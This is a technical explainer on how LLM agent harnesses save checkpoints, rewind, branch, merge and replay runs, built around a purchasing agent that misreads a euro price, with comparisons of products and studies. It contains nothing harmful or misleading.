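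The new channel type is still in beta. Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made harness for long tasks, uses it for messages and files. Agents built with LangChain's create_agent function save full copies unless the developer chooses otherwise, as LangChain's developers confirmed in the forum thread *Will DeltaChannel be the default for AgentState.messages, or expected to stay opt-in?*. Developers should set the snapshot interval themselves, because the documentation gives conflicting defaults. LangChain's technical reference, *DeltaChannel*, gives one full snapshot per 100 updates, Runkle gives one per 1,000, and LangChain's guide to the runtime says there are no snapshots by default.

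LangChain warns in its release notes that versions before 1.2 can't read the new checkpoints, so a developer who upgrades and then returns to an older version has to convert the saved conversations with a recovery script or discard them.

LangGraph can resume only from a checkpoint, and it reruns everything after it with new model and tool calls. A missing checkpoint is therefore a bigger problem than it is in an event log, where the program can apply the recorded events to reach any step. Suppose the purchasing agent hands steps 50 to 70 to a helper agent built as a graph within the main graph. LangChain explains that, by default, the main graph treats the helper's whole run as one super-step. To return to a point before the misreading at step 60, the operator has to go back to step 49 and run the helper again from the start.

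LangGraph also lets developers choose when it saves:

| Mode | When LangGraph saves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| sync | Before the next step starts | Each step waits for the save |
| async | While the next step runs | A crash can lose a checkpoint |
| exit | When the run ends or pauses for a person | No checkpoints from the middle of the run |

In exit mode, an uninterrupted purchasing run would leave no checkpoint between its start and step 180.

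### How often to save and check

If the agent must redo work after a restore, the snapshot interval affects the bill for model calls as well as disk space. *RippleCP* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether a particular snapshot is worth taking. The tester starts two runs from the same state, saves the snapshot in only one, and later causes the same failure in both. The tester then compares the time, tokens and tool calls each run uses to repeat work, along with the resources used for saving and restoring. Since an agent may behave differently each time, the tester has to repeat the comparison.

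A snapshot is more useful if something has checked that the state in it is correct. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often an agent should stop for such a check. In their model, each step goes wrong independently with probability ε. After every *k* steps, the harness runs a check that costs as much as *c* model calls, and if the check finds an error, the agent goes back and repeats all *k* steps. The expected cost of *n* steps is

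T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)<sup>−k</sup>

Suppose an agent checks its work every k steps and repeats the segment if it finds an error. A task of n steps then has n/k segments. If a step costs 1, a check costs c, and each step has an error with probability ε, one attempt at a segment costs k + c, and it takes (1 − ε)<sup>−k</sup> attempts on average to complete the segment without an error. More frequent checks cost more but reduce the amount of repeated work. When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the total cost is lowest near k = √(c/ε). For example, if 1% of steps have an error and a step and a check each cost one model call, the agent should check about every 10 steps.

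Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. They counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, the ones that used the fewest calls in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. But an ordinary program did the checking and never made a mistake. The purchasing agent has no such check for a misread currency, and an error that passes one check goes into every later snapshot.

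### How long old snapshots last

An operator who discovers a mistake late needs a snapshot from before it, but many systems delete old snapshots. Anthropic's *Checkpointing* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, records the state of the code before each user prompt that starts a turn, not before each step. If the user had given the whole purchasing task in one prompt, the only point to return to would be before step 1. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent of these points in a session. By default, it deletes all of a session's file snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one, and trying to rewind to a deleted snapshot can fail with the message "No files were restored".

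According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's data folder, the same 30-day default applies to most conversation transcripts and to the session's scratchpad, but not to the memory files that Claude Code writes for later sessions. If a user noticed the wrong price after six weeks, the memory "Supplier A charges $9,200 for this pump" could still be there, but the transcript that showed the euro sign would be gone.

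Users can change the period. The developer Simon Willison (2025) had 379 MB of session logs when he recommended setting it to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Apart from saving disk space, deleting logs sooner can protect sensitive data. Anthropic suggests a shorter period because the transcripts are unencrypted and can contain passwords.

LangChain's hosted service keeps checkpoints indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit, which can either delete the whole conversation or keep only its latest checkpoint. Keeping the latest checkpoint lets the agent continue, but it doesn't help if the error is discovered late, because by step 180 the latest checkpoint contains the error. LangChain also has a Postgres checkpointer that only ever stores the latest checkpoint, so it can't return the agent to an earlier one.

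Deleting events does more damage than deleting snapshots. With the full log, a program can rebuild any step even if every snapshot is gone. Once the old events are gone, it can't go back further than the oldest remaining snapshot. In the purchasing run, 120 steps passed between the misreading and its discovery. If the harness saves a snapshot every 20 steps and has deleted the early events, it needs to keep the last eight snapshots, from step 40 to step 180, to have one from before the error. If it keeps only the last five, the oldest is from step 100, and all five contain the wrong price.

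If a harness stores only the changes between full snapshots, deleting old data can make later changes unusable. Suppose LangGraph has a full snapshot at step 50 and only changes after that, and a cleanup program deletes everything up to step 100. LangGraph then has no earlier state to which it can apply the changes from step 101 onwards. A LangChain forum user, replying to pengben945 in *DeltaChannel + RemoveMessage message compression*, warns that LangGraph would rebuild the message history as empty without reporting an error. The cleanup program therefore has to save a full snapshot at step 100 before it deletes anything.

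## Rewinding a conversation and branching from an earlier step

To return the purchasing agent to step 59, the harness builds the next context from steps 1 to 59 and leaves out the 121 steps that followed. It can delete the later steps, hide them, or keep them and start a new branch from step 59. The model receives the same text in all three cases, but the choice matters to people who have to investigate the mistake or who later decide that the rewind was a mistake.

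### Cutting off, retracting and branching

Cutting off the history means deleting every event after number 236, the last event of step 59. This is the simplest method, but without a backup it permanently destroys the record of the misreading and anything useful from the later steps, such as delivery terms that a third supplier sent at step 90.

With a retraction marker, the harness appends event 721, an instruction to leave events 237 to 720 out of the context. The harness can reverse the rewind by appending another event that cancels the marker. This method fails if any program that reads the log ignores the marker. If the program that writes long-term memories reads the raw events, it will find "$9,200" and save it again.

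When the harness branches, it starts a second line of events from event 236. The operator can return to the original line by making it current again. Both runs can act, so if someone resumes the original by accident, the agent may send another email recommending Supplier A.

| Method | What the model sees | What the operator can inspect | How to undo the rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | Steps 1 to 59 | Steps 1 to 59 | Restore a backup |
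| Retraction marker | Steps 1 to 59 | All 180 steps and the marker | Append an event that cancels the marker |
| Branch | Steps 1 to 59 | Both branches | Switch back to the original branch |

A retraction marker can also hide only some of the steps after step 59. The operator might hide step 60 alone and keep the later work, but would then have to find and hide every later trace of the error. Model providers generally reject a tool result without its matching tool call, so the harness has to hide the two together.

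### How L3M rewinds past a compaction

L3M, the Amazon harness that lets only one process write to each log, records a rewind by adding a retraction marker to the log. Before every model call, it computes the context from the log. It drops retracted records, replaces summarized messages with their summaries, and turns state changes, such as a new budget, into short notes for the model.

For simplicity, this example assumes that L3M stores one record per step, with the system prompt as record 0. The compaction at step 120 replaced steps 1 to 110 with a summary. The table compares the context after step 180 with the contexts two different rewinds would produce.

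| Record | Content | No rewind | Rewind to step 139 | Rewind to step 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | System prompt | In full | In full | In full |
| 1–59 | Work before the misreading | Summary only | Summary only | In full |
| 60 | "Supplier A charges $9,200" | Summary only | Summary only | Hidden |
| 61–110 | Work based on that price | Summary only | Summary only | Hidden |
| 111–119 | More work | In full | In full | Hidden |
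| 120 | Summary of 1–110: "A preferred on price" | In full | In full | Hidden |
| 121–139 | More work | In full | In full | Hidden |
| 140–180 | The email and everything after it | In full | Hidden | Hidden |
| 181 | The rewind | Not yet written | Not shown to the model | Not shown to the model |

Returning to step 139 removes the email from the context but keeps the summary, which includes the preference for Supplier A. Returning to step 59 also removes the summary, which was recorded later, and restores the first 59 steps in their original wording. A harness that overwrites old messages when it compacts them can't restore those steps, because by step 180 it has only the summary, which already contains the mistake.

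Eisenach and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that a rewind removes everything after its target from the model's view. The proof covers only the conversation, not outside effects such as an email already in a colleague's inbox. L3M also restores files that the agent changed through certain tools.

Records 60 to 180 stay in the log after the rewind. To recover the abandoned run, an operator can fork from record 180. This creates a new agent with the conversation up to that point and no more permissions than the old agent had.

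Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. With a shell and three attempts per task, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks, against 59.5% for Claude Code with the same model. They attribute the gap to a harness they haven't yet tuned. L3M is good evidence that a harness can rewind without losing history, but the tests didn't measure whether rewinding improves task success.

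### Rewinding in four products

LangGraph always branches when a developer rewinds a conversation. The developer can resume from an old checkpoint as it is, or change the saved state first with the update_state function. This function adds a new checkpoint that descends from the old one and leaves the original history intact, so LangChain warns that it doesn't roll anything back.

Changes made with update_state pass through the functions that normally combine new values with old ones. If the function for the agent's notes appends each new note to a list, writing "A: €9,200" leaves the wrong note, "A: $9,200, cheapest", in the list. Returning to a checkpoint from before step 61 avoids the problem, since the wrong note isn't there yet.

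After a few rewinds, a LangGraph conversation contains several paths. The function that lists its checkpoints returns them newest first, ten by default, regardless of path. LangChain therefore tells developers to trace a path by following each checkpoint's link to its parent. An operator who reads the list as a single history could easily attribute the wrong price to the new branch.

To rewind in Claude Code, the user picks an earlier prompt from a menu and chooses whether to restore the conversation, the code or both. Claude Code saves the shortened conversation only when the user sends the next prompt. If the user exits before then, the removed messages return when the session is resumed, but any restored files stay restored, so the files no longer match the conversation. Anthropic recommends the separate /branch command for users who want to keep the original session.

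The same menu can replace everything after the chosen prompt with a summary. This saves space, and the original messages stay in the session's transcript. But it isn't a safe way to remove a mistake, because a summary of steps 60 to 180 would probably include the preference for Supplier A.

Google's Agent Development Kit added a rewind function in late 2025. Much like L3M's, it keeps the old events in the log, and the harness ignores them when it builds the next context. It restores the session's own state but not state shared with the user's other sessions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Agents SDK let a developer shorten a stored conversation by deleting items one at a time from the end. They also had an optional session type that could branch from an earlier user message.

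| Product | Where a rewind can start | What happens to the later messages |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Any saved checkpoint | They stay in the history as another path |
| Claude Code | A user prompt | They leave the conversation once the user sends another prompt |
| Google Agent Development Kit (2025) | A user request | They stay in the log, hidden from the model |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (2025) | Any item, by deleting those after it; a user message, with branching | Deleted, or kept on the original branch |

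For the purchasing agent, the points a tool can restart from matter more than how it treats old messages. Google's kit, like Claude Code, can't return to a point partway through a request. Unless the user sent a new message just before step 60, only LangGraph or deleting items one by one can get the agent back to step 59.

### Comparing branches

Suppose the agent reads the euro sign correctly on the new branch and recommends Supplier B. The two branches are easier to compare by their computed state: the notes, the prices in each tool call and the final recommendation. A line-by-line comparison of the conversations is of little use, because the model words almost every message differently the second time.

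| | Original branch | New branch |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's price | $9,200 | €9,200, or $10,580 |
| Supplier B's price | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Recommendation | A | B |
| Third supplier's delivery terms | Received at step 90 | Not requested |

The last row shows why an operator might want something from the abandoned branch. A single pair of branches is weak evidence about any other difference between them, because a live rerun can vary even when nothing has changed.

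### Why conversations are hard to merge

Git merges two versions of a file by comparing each with the version they both started from. If only one side changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both sides changed the same passage in different ways, Git reports a conflict for a person to resolve. This works well for program code because changes to separate parts of a file are often independent, and tests can show whether the combined program still runs.

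In a conversation, every message depends on those before it. If each branch of the purchasing run stores the conversation as a single text file, merging the two branches in Git produces one conflict that covers all of the new work, because both added text after step 59. If each message is its own file, Git finds no conflict and keeps both sets of new messages. The merged conversation never took place, and it lists A as the cheapest supplier in one message and B in another.

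Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, tested this with short lessons that agents had stored in Git. Two programs added lessons on separate branches, including five planted pairs that contradicted each other. With one file per topic, Git reported all five contradictions as conflicts. Joining the two sets of lessons end to end kept all five without a warning. Git also missed them when each file was named by a hash of its content, because different lessons never had the same file name. The lessons were stand-ins written for the test, so the test shows that the mechanism works but does not show that agents do better with merged memories.

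Other designs avoid a full merge. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* proposes copying selected messages from one branch into another. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes operating system support for agents that try several approaches in parallel. Once one branch commits its changes, the others can't commit theirs. This settles conflicts between files, but the first branch to commit isn't necessarily right, since an agent that skips a step such as checking the currency would probably finish sooner.

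For the purchasing agent, the operator only needs to copy the third supplier's original message to the new branch, with a note of where it came from. Copying the model's later discussion of that message would be riskier, because the model may have compared the terms with A's wrong price.

### Git Context Controller

Some researchers give the agent itself Git-like commands for managing its context. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Git Context Controller*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, have the agent keep its history in a folder. The folder contains a project plan shared by all branches and, for each branch, a detailed log, a list of progress summaries and a description of the project's files and settings. The agent decides when to use four commands:

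| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| COMMIT | Writes a summary of progress and saves it with the current files |
| BRANCH | Starts an empty log for a different approach, from the latest saved summary |
| MERGE | Combines the summaries of two branches into a new one and joins their logs, marking where each entry came from |
| CONTEXT | Retrieves the plan, an earlier summary or part of a log |

MERGE avoids Git's problem with conversations by rewriting the two histories as one summary, which can carry over an error from either branch. BRANCH is meant for trying alternatives rather than recovery, since it starts from the latest summary, not from a chosen step such as 59.

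On the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 80.2% with Git Context Controller. It solved 74.0% with a method that regularly folds older work into summaries, and 66.6% with a standard coding harness. The gain came with more work: an average of 110.7 tool calls per task, against 84.1 and 62.4. Wu and colleagues also added the parts one group at a time:

| Parts in use | Tasks solved |
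|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Project plan and COMMIT | 69.1% |
| Detailed logs and CONTEXT added | 75.3% |
| Description of files and settings added | 77.8% |
| BRANCH and MERGE added | 80.2% |

Branching and merging account for 2.4 points, or 12 of 500 tasks. The largest gain came from keeping detailed logs and letting the agent look things up in them, which doesn't require branches.

A later test by another group was much less favourable. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran Git Context Controller in three harnesses on five kinds of task, with two models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored below the unmodified harness in 11 of 15 combinations of harness and task. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, it scored above the unmodified harness in 10 of 15. The effect was more consistent by task than by model, since with both models and in all three harnesses it improved searching for answers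 and worsened the writing of research reports.

Unlike in the original tasks, a simulated user kept changing the requirements over seven turns. Yang and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that adding version-control commands to a harness reliably improves its performance.

### Where versioning did not improve accuracy

GitOfThoughts stores every step of a model's reasoning as a Git commit, with a score and a label for success or failure. Failed attempts stay in the history, and an investigator can search them or compare two attempts line by line. Shekar and colleagues also tested whether such a history makes a model more accurate on later problems, comparing Git with a plain text file, two kinds of database and no memory.

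In an early run on 40 difficult science questions, the agent with Git memory scored 15 points higher than the agent with none. The gain fell to 1 point on a larger sample of 98 questions, a repeat planned in advance to check the early result. On 500 mathematics problems, a model with Git memory got 65.8% right, against 66.6% without memory. No other memory store did reliably better. Asking the model each question five times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 70.0%.

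The full GitOfThoughts system scored 47% on the science questions, compared with 33% for a single model call, but it had ten minutes per question instead of one. Shekar and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra computation and to making the model argue for each of the four possible answers, not to Git.

Memory helped only when the store contained a solved problem almost identical to the new one. Accuracy then rose by 12 to 13.5 points with a small model and by 22.5 to 28.5 points with a larger one. A solved problem that used the same method with different numbers didn't help either model. An agent that has just rewound is about to face the same step again, which is similar to the case where memory helped. A note such as "A's quote is in euros" may therefore help it, even though general lessons from other tasks do not.

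The case for Git here is based on its record-keeping, which was fast, taking about 15 milliseconds to write an entry and 48 to search for one. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the accuracy results may not hold for the strongest models.

### What a rerun costs

Returning a third of the way into a run saves much less than a third of the input. Each call sends the whole conversation so far, so late steps cost more than early ones. Suppose every step adds 500 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, and ignore compaction. Step *t* then sends 500*t* tokens, and a run of *n* steps sends

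500(1 + 2 + … + n) = 250n(n + 1)

For 180 steps, that comes to 8,145,000 tokens. Steps 1 to 59 account for 885,000 of them, so rerunning steps 60 to 180 sends 7,260,000 tokens, 11% fewer than starting over. In general, returning to a point a fraction *x* of the way through saves about *x*² of the input. To save half, the operator would have to return to about step 127.

The saving in time is larger. The rerun needs 121 model calls instead of 180, so the model writes about a third less text if its replies are of similar length. This also lowers the bill, because providers charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads.

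Prompt caching reduces the processing needed each time the conversation is resent. A model has to process its entire input before it writes a reply, but the provider can store the results and reuse them if the next input begins with exactly the same text. In a normal run, each context starts with a copy of the previous one, so only the newest step needs full processing.

In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Text read from the cache cost a tenth of that, and text written to the cache for five minutes cost 25% extra. At those prices, the input costs would be as follows:

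| | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 8.145 million | $24.44 | $2.75 |
| Steps 60 to 180, with steps 1 to 59 still in the cache | 7.26 million | $21.78 | $2.39 |
| Steps 60 to 180, after the cache has expired | 7.26 million | $21.78 | $2.49 |

A different base price would change all the dollar amounts in proportion. Caching cuts the bill by almost 90%, while rewinding still saves only 10 to 13% compared with starting over. An expired cache adds ten cents, which matters little for a single run.

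The position of an edit affects how much of the cache can be reused. Cutting the conversation off after step 59 leaves the earlier steps unchanged, so their cache can be reused. Removing only step 60 changes everything from that point on, and the next call has to process 60,000 tokens again. Adding a note about the failed attempt after step 59 also preserves more of the cache than adding it to the system prompt at the top.

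Caching may save less energy than money. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with a failed call and measured the electricity the agents used to recover. Keeping the cache cut the input that had to be processed afresh by 86% but cut energy use by only 8%, because writing replies, running tools and waiting also use energy. The agents' contexts had at most 7,333 tokens. In separate tests of single calls, a cached call used 54% of the energy of an uncached one at 4,000 tokens and 10% near 32,000 tokens. The purchasing agent's context at step 59 was close to the longer length, at 29,500 tokens.

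The comparison should also include failed attempts. Panigrahy and colleagues divide the energy of all runs, including failures, by the number of runs that end correctly, and the same can be done with tokens. Including the original run, a restart brings the total to 16.29 million input tokens and a rewind to 15.41 million. If 80% of restarts succeed, the rewind uses fewer tokens per success only if it succeeds at least 76% of the time. It would therefore lose its advantage if it left the agent even slightly more confused than a fresh start would.

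### Tests of task success

The most direct test of rewinding comes from *AgentRewind*. When its agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint from a list and write a note about what went wrong. The harness then restores the conversation and the working folder to that checkpoint and adds the note. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a set of 82 long engineering tasks and switched off one part of the system at a time:

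| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without rewinding the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without rewinding the files | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Rewinding the conversation added about 22 points when agents also rewound the files and carried back a note. Agents that rewound the conversation but not the files did worse than agents that never rewound, presumably because they found file changes that their history didn't explain. Agents that went back without a note also did worse, and may have repeated the same mistake.

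One task shows how the parts of AgentRewind work together. An agent had repaired a software library and then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files it had to preserve. An agent that carried on from there recreated the files, but not exactly. Another restarted 26 times. Each restart restored the files but discarded the repairs, and the agent never finished. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, and used its note to choose the right setting.

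The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the same state, once with rewinding and once without. With rewinding, 30% recovered, compared with 8% without it. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they hadn't designed, where the agent completed 83.1% of tasks with rewinding and 78.7% without it. In their own benchmark, a checker reported the first unmet requirement after every submission, so the agent had evidence that something was wrong. The purchasing agent had no such signal for 120 steps.

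Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that rewinding helps more when the agent keeps the lessons it learned before the rewind. They tested DeepSeek-V3 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The plain agent succeeded on 67.9% of tasks. Restoring an earlier state without keeping any lessons raised this to 69.4%, keeping lessons without restoring anything raised it to 70.5%, and doing both raised it to 76.8%.

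Their notes leave out claims about the current state, because a rewind can make such claims false. For example, after a return to step 59, "the comparison of suppliers is finished" is no longer true, though "Supplier A quotes in euros" still is.

Yu and colleagues also tested GA-Rollback, a rollback method from 2025, on three benchmarks with three models. It scored below an agent with no recovery method in seven of the nine combinations. On ScienceWorld it rewound about three times per task, while their own method rewound about once. Frequent rewinding can discard good work along with bad, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

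Panigrahy and colleagues also ran a small test of mistakes that produce no error message, such as the misread price. They planted wrong steps early in a task and excluded the runs in which the agent corrected itself. In the remaining runs, agents that continued with the wrong step in their history finished 3 of 13 correctly, and agents that restarted finished 12 of 13. The two groups didn't contain the same tasks, because agents had corrected themselves on different tasks in each group. After late tool errors that the agent could see, agents that continued finished 24 of 30 tasks, those that repeated only the interrupted turn finished 27, and those that restarted finished 28. Even with the mismatch in tasks, the gap in the first test is large enough to suggest that an unnoticed mistake does far more damage than a failed call.

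A rewind can also help when the user changes the task. Yang and colleagues' GitHarness saves the agent's work after each user message and picks the earlier version that best fits the new request. In one harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 74% of coding tasks, compared with 67% for the unmodified harness and 68% for starting over each time, so the practical gain from returning to an earlier version was about 6 points. The gain was 30 points over a variant of GitHarness that always continued from the latest version, which solved 44% and used three and a half times as many tokens.

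## Replaying a run when the model's answers vary

After returning the purchasing agent to step 59, the operator can find out from the log alone how the agent came to write "$9,200". Finding out whether it would do so again requires new calls to the model, which can answer differently even when the request is identical.

### Two meanings of "replay"

A recorded replay repeats the misreading every time, because it takes the model's original response from the log. A developer can stop the replay at any step and inspect the state, but can't learn whether the misreading was rare or close to certain. A live rerun calls the model again, so it gives some evidence of how likely the misreading was.

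Developers call both of these "replay". In LangGraph, the word means a live rerun, which LangChain says also repeats any pauses for a person's approval. A developer who expected a recorded replay could accidentally send the colleague a second email. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, lists five replay modes. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets certain conditions for an exact repeat, without repeating anything.

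There is also a useful method in between, which *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls controlled replay:

| Method | Model responses | Tool results | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replay | From the log | From the log | What happened |
| Controlled replay | New | From a frozen copy or a fixed rule | What the model might do with the same information |
| Live rerun | New | New | What might happen now |

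Controlled replay needs a rule for tool calls that the original run never made. If the model calls a tool to look up Supplier A's delivery terms during replay, and the log has no result for that call, the harness has to stop, return an error or make the call for real.

### Why a live rerun can turn out differently

The most familiar cause is sampling. A model scores every possible next token, and the harness or provider usually has it pick one at random, favouring high scores. If the dollar sign has a 10% chance at step 60 and the euro sign a 90% chance, about one run in ten will contain the misreading. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 makes the model always pick the highest-scoring token, but some current frontier models don't accept a temperature setting (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026).

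Even at temperature 0, the scores themselves can change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

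A model server chooses the order in which it adds numbers partly by how many requests it is processing at once. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When one request runs alone, the chip splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests run together, there is enough work to keep each unit busy without splitting sums, so each unit adds whole rows in order, as a + b + c + d. The purchasing agent's scores at step 60 can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the time.

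The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost the same score. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one case in which a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and a different token then scored highest. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that the rest of the answer then usually diverges quickly.

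How often this matters depends on the task. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at temperature 0 and varied only the load on the server. The wording changed on 790 problems with one model and 484 with the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Qi and colleagues asked a model to write tool calls for 188 queries, and two of the calls changed when the other requests in the batch changed.

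An agent has many more chances to diverge, since each action affects what it sees next. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how often coding agents diverge at temperature 0. The test restored a run to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt its files, and let the same model continue from the same history. A small model took a different action at some point in 90 to 96% of these reruns, and a larger one in 50 to 53%. The two models also used different compressed number formats, so size alone may not explain the difference. None of the 359 reruns changed whether the agent solved its task, but the agents solved at most 3% of tasks, which left little room for a change.

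The other sources of variation lie outside the model's arithmetic:

| Source | What could differ for the purchasing agent | What a recorded replay needs from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Model update or retirement | A new version reads the quote differently | The original response |
| Tool results | Supplier A has changed its price | The original result |
| Clock | The prompt contains today's date | The time the harness read |
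| Parallel calls | B's quote arrives before A's | The order in which results arrived |

If a provider has retired the model, the operator must use another, which makes the rerun a different experiment. When Gonuguntla switched models early in a run, the first action changed in about three-quarters of cases. Without a switch, the first action changed in 35% of early reruns with the small model and 6% with the larger one.

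New tool results can change which answer is correct. Supplier A was more expensive at $1.15 to the euro, but if the euro has since fallen to $1.05, A's pump costs $9,660 and A is the cheaper supplier. A live rerun that recommends A would then be right, but an operator who looked only at the recommendation would think the misreading had happened again.

Parallel calls can make a replay differ from the original run, which is easy to overlook because every call may return the same result. If the agent requests both quotes at once and the harness adds them to the context as they arrive, a different arrival order produces a different context. Stately's library logs the order in which calls finish, and replay follows that order.

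### How ActiveGraph replays a run from its log

ActiveGraph, the system in *The Log is the Agent*, makes no attempt to get the same answer from the model twice. It stores each answer and reuses it when the same request comes up again:

1. Before a model call, the harness computes a hash of the whole request: the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format.
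2. It makes the call and appends the response to the log, with the hash as its key.
3. During a replay, the harness runs its own code again and builds each request afresh. If the log has a response for that hash, the harness uses it and makes no call.
4. If the log has no such response, the next move depends on the mode. In permissive mode, the harness makes a new call and records the result as part of a new run. In strict mode, it compares the new events with the recorded ones as it goes, and stops at the first mismatch.

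Tool calls work the same way, with a hash of the arguments and the tool's name as the key. The list in step 1 doesn't include the temperature, so if the hash covers only the listed parts, a replay wouldn't detect a change to the temperature alone.

The method works only if the harness's code builds the same requests each time, so that code has to follow the same rules as the function f that computes state from a log. ActiveGraph doesn't check this in advance, so a function that reads the clock can run normally and pass a permissive replay. A strict replay will fail and report the first event that differs.

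A successful strict replay shows that the code rebuilds the same run when given the same responses, but it is not evidence that the model would give those responses again.

The paper demonstrates the design on one example, an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produce identical logs. All the model and tool responses come from files supplied with the software, so the example shows that the replay mechanism works but doesn't test it with a live model. The paper doesn't measure task performance or claim that agents do better with this design.

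### One changed word at step 60

Suppose the harness adds the instruction "Note the price in this quote" at step 60. A developer suspects the wording, changes "Note" to "Copy", and replays the purchasing run with ActiveGraph's rule:

| Steps | Does the request match? | Permissive mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 59 | Yes | Uses the stored responses | Uses the stored responses |
| 60 | No, one word differs | Calls the model | Stops at event 237, the model request |
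| 61 to 180 | No, the context still contains the new word | Calls the model every time | Never gets there |

A one-word edit changes the hash just as a new prompt would. Even if the model gives the same answer at step 60, word for word, the edited instruction stays in every later request until something removes it, so those requests don't match either. If the developer had edited the system prompt instead, no stored response would match.

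The harness can still reuse stored tool results after the model's responses differ from the recorded run. If the model calls compare_prices(9200, 9900) again, the harness can return the stored result. If the model takes the euro sign into account and requests a different comparison, the harness has to run the tool, and any new call to send an email will send a real one.

An edit disrupts less of the replay when an agent doesn't put everything into one conversation. Each ActiveGraph function builds its own prompt from part of the state, so a request that doesn't include the changed text can still match a recorded one.

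### Running only the changed code

The developer might decide that the prompt was fine and that compare_prices should not have compared two prices without checking their currencies. To test this, the developer needs to run the new version of the tool on the agent's original mistake. A live rerun might not reproduce the mistake, and a full recorded replay would return the tool's old result without running the new code.

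*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to do this, called cut-point replay. The developer chooses which calls to run live, and the harness takes the rest from the log. Here, the harness would supply the model's original request to compare 9200 with 9900, then run the new compare_prices. The test passes if the tool rejects the request.

Chawla and Koul tried it on six incidents, including one with an invoice in the wrong currency. For each incident, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the corrected one. A comparison method that took every result from the log failed both versions, because it never ran the tool. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the cut-point tests detected 51 of them. Another 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. The tests also missed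 the remaining 31, which changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action.

These tests are useful for checking a repair against a known mistake, but Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated models. Chronicle doesn't yet record parallel tool calls. It matches stored responses to calls by position, so the third model call receives the third recorded response. Replay stops if the number of calls changes, but a call with an edited prompt can still receive the old response.

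### When new code meets an old history

Companies were replaying programs from logs before they had agents. Durable-execution systems such as Temporal let long-running programs continue after a crash, and many developers now run agents on them. The developer divides the program into workflow code, which decides what to do next, and activities, which handle operations whose results can vary, such as calling a model or querying a database.

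Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains that after a crash, a new process runs the workflow code again from the beginning. Each time the code requests an activity, Temporal checks the event history for a matching event. If that event has a result, Temporal returns it to the code instead of running the activity again. Once the code passes the last recorded event, it starts making real requests.

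The workflow code therefore has to make the same requests in the same order every time. In Temporal's example, a program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. In the first run it draws 84 and starts the wait. During the replay it draws 14 and skips the wait, so its next request doesn't match the history and the replay can't continue. Temporal provides its own functions for getting the time and random numbers, which record the values so that a replay can reuse them.

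A developer can cause the same mismatch by improving the code. Jones (2026), in *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes*, builds a research agent that makes a plan, carries out three research steps and waits for permission to write a summary. While one run is waiting, Jones releases a new version that checks the facts after each research step:

| Position | The unfinished run's history | What the new code requests |
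|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a plan | Make a plan |
| 2 | Research step 1 | Research step 1 |
| 3 | Research step 2 | Check the facts from step 1 |

The run gets stuck at position 3, although it had finished all three research steps. By default, Temporal keeps retrying instead of ending the run, so restoring the old code would let it continue.

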